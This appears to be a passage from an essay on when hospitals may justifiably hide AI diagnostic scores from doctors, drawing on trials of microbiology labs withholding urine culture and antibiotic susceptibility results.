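Suppose a rule hides 70% of the tool's wrong scores and 10% of its right ones. The rule's usefulness depends on how often the tool is wrong.

| Share of the tool's scores that are wrong | Wrong scores hidden, per 1,000 | Right scores hidden, per 1,000 | Share of hidden scores that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 140 | 80 | 64% |
| 10% | 70 | 90 | 44% |
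| 5% | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| 2% | 14 | 98 | 13% |

The rule is equally good in every row, but as the tool improves, most of the scores the rule hides are correct. Developers can respond by hiding fewer scores. But if the tool is wrong 2% of the time, even a perfect rule could protect doctors from only 20 wrong scores in every 1,000 the tool produces.

Brown and colleagues' simulations fit this arithmetic, since showing every prediction was always the best policy once the AI was nearly perfect. Hiding advice is also harmful when a tool clearly outperforms its users, as the AI agent did with the junior specialists in Huang and colleagues' study of hormonal disorders.

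Such a comparison also depends on the specialists' own accuracy, and a tool can improve overall while staying poor on a particular kind of patient. Doctors may also trust a better tool so much that they stop noticing its few remaining errors, which could be serious. So greater accuracy alone doesn't rule out hiding the tool's advice. But if the tool has improved and nothing else has changed, older evidence for hiding its advice will overstate the benefit.

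### Stricter hiding, stronger proof

The hospital needs stronger evidence for forms of withholding in which its mistakes would do more harm and be harder to find. If it wrongly delays a score or puts it behind a button, the doctor can still see it. If it wrongly hides the score but tells her so, the patient loses the benefit of that information, but she can ask for a second opinion. If it hides the score without telling her, nobody can spot the mistake. A rule that applies to only one doctor also rests on few cases and insults her.

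| Form of withholding | What the hospital should be able to show |
|---|---|
| Delay until a first diagnosis | A sensible reason, and a check that the wait does not slow urgent care |
| Button | The same, and logs of how often doctors press it and how the patients of those who never press it fare |
| Announced hiding of an unreliable range from everyone | The tool's record in that range on the hospital's own patients, and a trial of the notice |
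| Hiding scores from one doctor because of a prediction about her | A trial in which hiding beat both a delay and a button, and enough of her own cases to show that she resembles the doctors it helped |
| Hiding without a notice in each case | All that the same rule would need with a notice, evidence that the notice would undo the benefit, and disclosure of the general rule |
| No access to the tool | For the whole staff, a comparison of care with and without the tool. For one doctor, the same as for hiding scores because of a prediction about her |

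For everything below the button in this table, the evidence should also pass six tests.

1. The people in the trial do the same job as the people the rule will govern. Noti and Chen's bail experiment, for all its care, used lay people.
2. They see the actual message, in the place on the screen where it will appear.
3. The results give missed cases and false alarms separately, for different groups of patients and for experienced and inexperienced staff.
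4. The trial compares hiding with a delay or a button as well as with showing everything. A policy can beat constant display and still be worse than a milder one.
5. The expert can get the score for a particular patient, and the hospital logs how often she does and what happens next.
6. The policy has an expiry date, and a new version of the tool ends it sooner.

The override in the fifth test partly answers the doctor's objection, because the doctor can still see the score after an extra step. It also lets the hospital keep checking its rule. If doctors who override the software are usually right to do so, the rule is hiding the wrong scores.

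### Laboratories that hold back results

Microbiology laboratories began withholding results from doctors before anyone proposed withholding AI advice. Many old people have bacteria in their urine that cause no symptoms and need no treatment. Antibiotics do not help these patients and can cause side effects and breed resistance, yet doctors often prescribe them after a positive culture. The results are accurate, but laboratories doubt what doctors will do with them, so the practice rests on doubt about people, as a reliance model does.

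*Modified reporting of positive urine cultures to reduce treatment of asymptomatic bacteriuria* (Rehan, Pratt and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in eight long-term care homes in St. John's, Canada. The researchers randomly assigned 100 positive cultures to a standard report, which named the bacteria and listed the antibiotics that would work, or a modified report, which withheld those details. The modified report said that the culture was positive, that it might or might not mean an infection, and that a doctor who suspected an infection should call the laboratory for the rest. Someone answered these calls day and night. A geriatrician then judged from the records whether each patient had an infection. The researchers counted treatment as appropriate if doctors treated an infection or left harmless bacteria alone.

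| | Standard report | Modified report |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate treatment | 25 of 49 (51%) | 31 of 51 (61%) |
| Harmless bacteria left untreated | 8 of 30 (27%) | 13 of 32 (41%) |
| Infections treated | 17 of 19 (89%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Deaths within 30 days | 0 | 2 |

The ten-point improvement could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.33). The researchers had planned for a much larger effect because an earlier trial by the same group, in acute-care hospitals, had raised appropriate treatment from 29 of 55 patients to 44 of 55. To detect a ten-point improvement reliably, they would have needed roughly 400 patients in each group. The result for hospital doctors therefore did not clearly hold for doctors in care homes, though both groups saw the same message. Rehan and colleagues suggest that care-home staff may believe more firmly in treating the bacteria.

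Staff also called the laboratory for the missing information more often, about roughly three in five modified reports compared with a third in the earlier work. (The paper gives 31 of 51 in one place and 29 in another.) When they called, 55% of patients got appropriate treatment, compared with 68% when they did not. The difference could easily be due to chance, and staff who called may have had more difficult patients, so it is at most weak evidence that doctors who insist on a result use it badly.

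The evidence of safety is weaker than the evidence of benefit. Two patients died, and the researchers judged neither death to be related to the modified report. One of the two had been treated anyway. No patient with a modified report developed a bloodstream infection, but with only 51 patients, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. Adverse events were somewhat more common with the modified report, but the difference could be due to chance. The paper's text mentions three untreated infections in the modified group, but its table shows one in that group and two in the standard group. Rehan and colleagues say they can't conclude that the modified report is safe in care homes.

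Milder measures may achieve much the same. Belk, Hammond and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of microbiology comment nudging on antibiotic use in asymptomatic bacteriuria*, studied a hospital in the southeastern United States that added a comment to its urine reports. Among patients with a positive culture and no symptoms, the share still on antibiotics after 72 hours fell from 55% of 104 to 38% of 100. The study compared the periods before and after the change, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Hospitals can also reduce needless cultures. In a project described in CIDRAP's *Diagnostic stewardship may help cut unneeded antibiotics for asymptomatic bacteriuria*, the share of patients who got antibiotics for harmless bacteria fell from 29.0% to 16.9%, mostly because doctors ordered fewer such cultures. Once a culture had come back positive, doctors treated almost the same share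 of symptom-free patients as before (82% at the start and 79% at the end). Rehan and colleagues compared their modified report only with the standard one, so their study doesn't show whether withholding the details adds anything to a comment or to fewer cultures.

A hospital in southern Israel used a cut-off instead. Gabay, Cherki and colleagues (2022) describe the policy in *The Safety and Impact of Raising the Urine Culture Reporting Threshold*. The laboratory gave full results only for heavy bacterial growth. It reported anything lighter as "low growth" and released the details on request. This is close to hiding all pneumonia scores between 40 and 60 from everyone, with a notice that the score is hidden and a button to show it.

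Laboratories also withhold some results that doctors would otherwise use to choose a drug. Under selective or cascade reporting, the laboratory tests bacteria against many antibiotics but reports the broad-spectrum ones only if the narrow ones fail. *Applying Diagnostic Stewardship to Proactively Optimize the Management of Urinary Tract Infections* reports that two American professional societies, for infectious diseases and for hospital epidemiology, support the method. According to a 2026 German review, *Requirements for the rational use of antibiotics based on antibiotic stewardship*, doctors in a Canadian study prescribed an antibiotic three times as often when the report named it, and selective reporting in France cut the share of one broad-spectrum group, the third-generation cephalosporins, by about 9%. The review adds that too few studies show whether selective reporting reduces resistance.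 In Conly's terms, the evidence is fairly good for the immediate goal of changing prescriptions but weak for the ultimate goal of reducing resistance.

Selective reporting looks more like unannounced hiding, because a doctor who doesn't know the convention can't tell from a short list that the laboratory tested other drugs. *Nudging in MicroBiology Laboratory Evaluation (NiMBLE)* (2026), a systematic review, nonetheless classes it as a nudge that leaves the clinician's autonomy intact. That is true if she knows the convention and can ask for the other results. Selective reporting also has a different purpose from hiding a pneumonia score. Each broad-spectrum prescription that doctors avoid helps keep the drug working for later patients, so the current patient may lose a little for their sake. Hiding a pneumonia score gives later patients no such benefit, so the hospital has to justify it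 by what it does for the patients whose scores the software hides.

The urine trials do fairly well on the six tests. They used practising doctors and the real message, counted infections and harmless bacteria separately, and let any doctor get the full result by telephone. They fall short on comparison with milder measures and on setting a date for retesting, and the care-home trial was too small to show safety. The laboratories also applied the same rule to every doctor, so their experience supports showing everyone a notice with a button, but gives little support to a program that hides good scores from one doctor.
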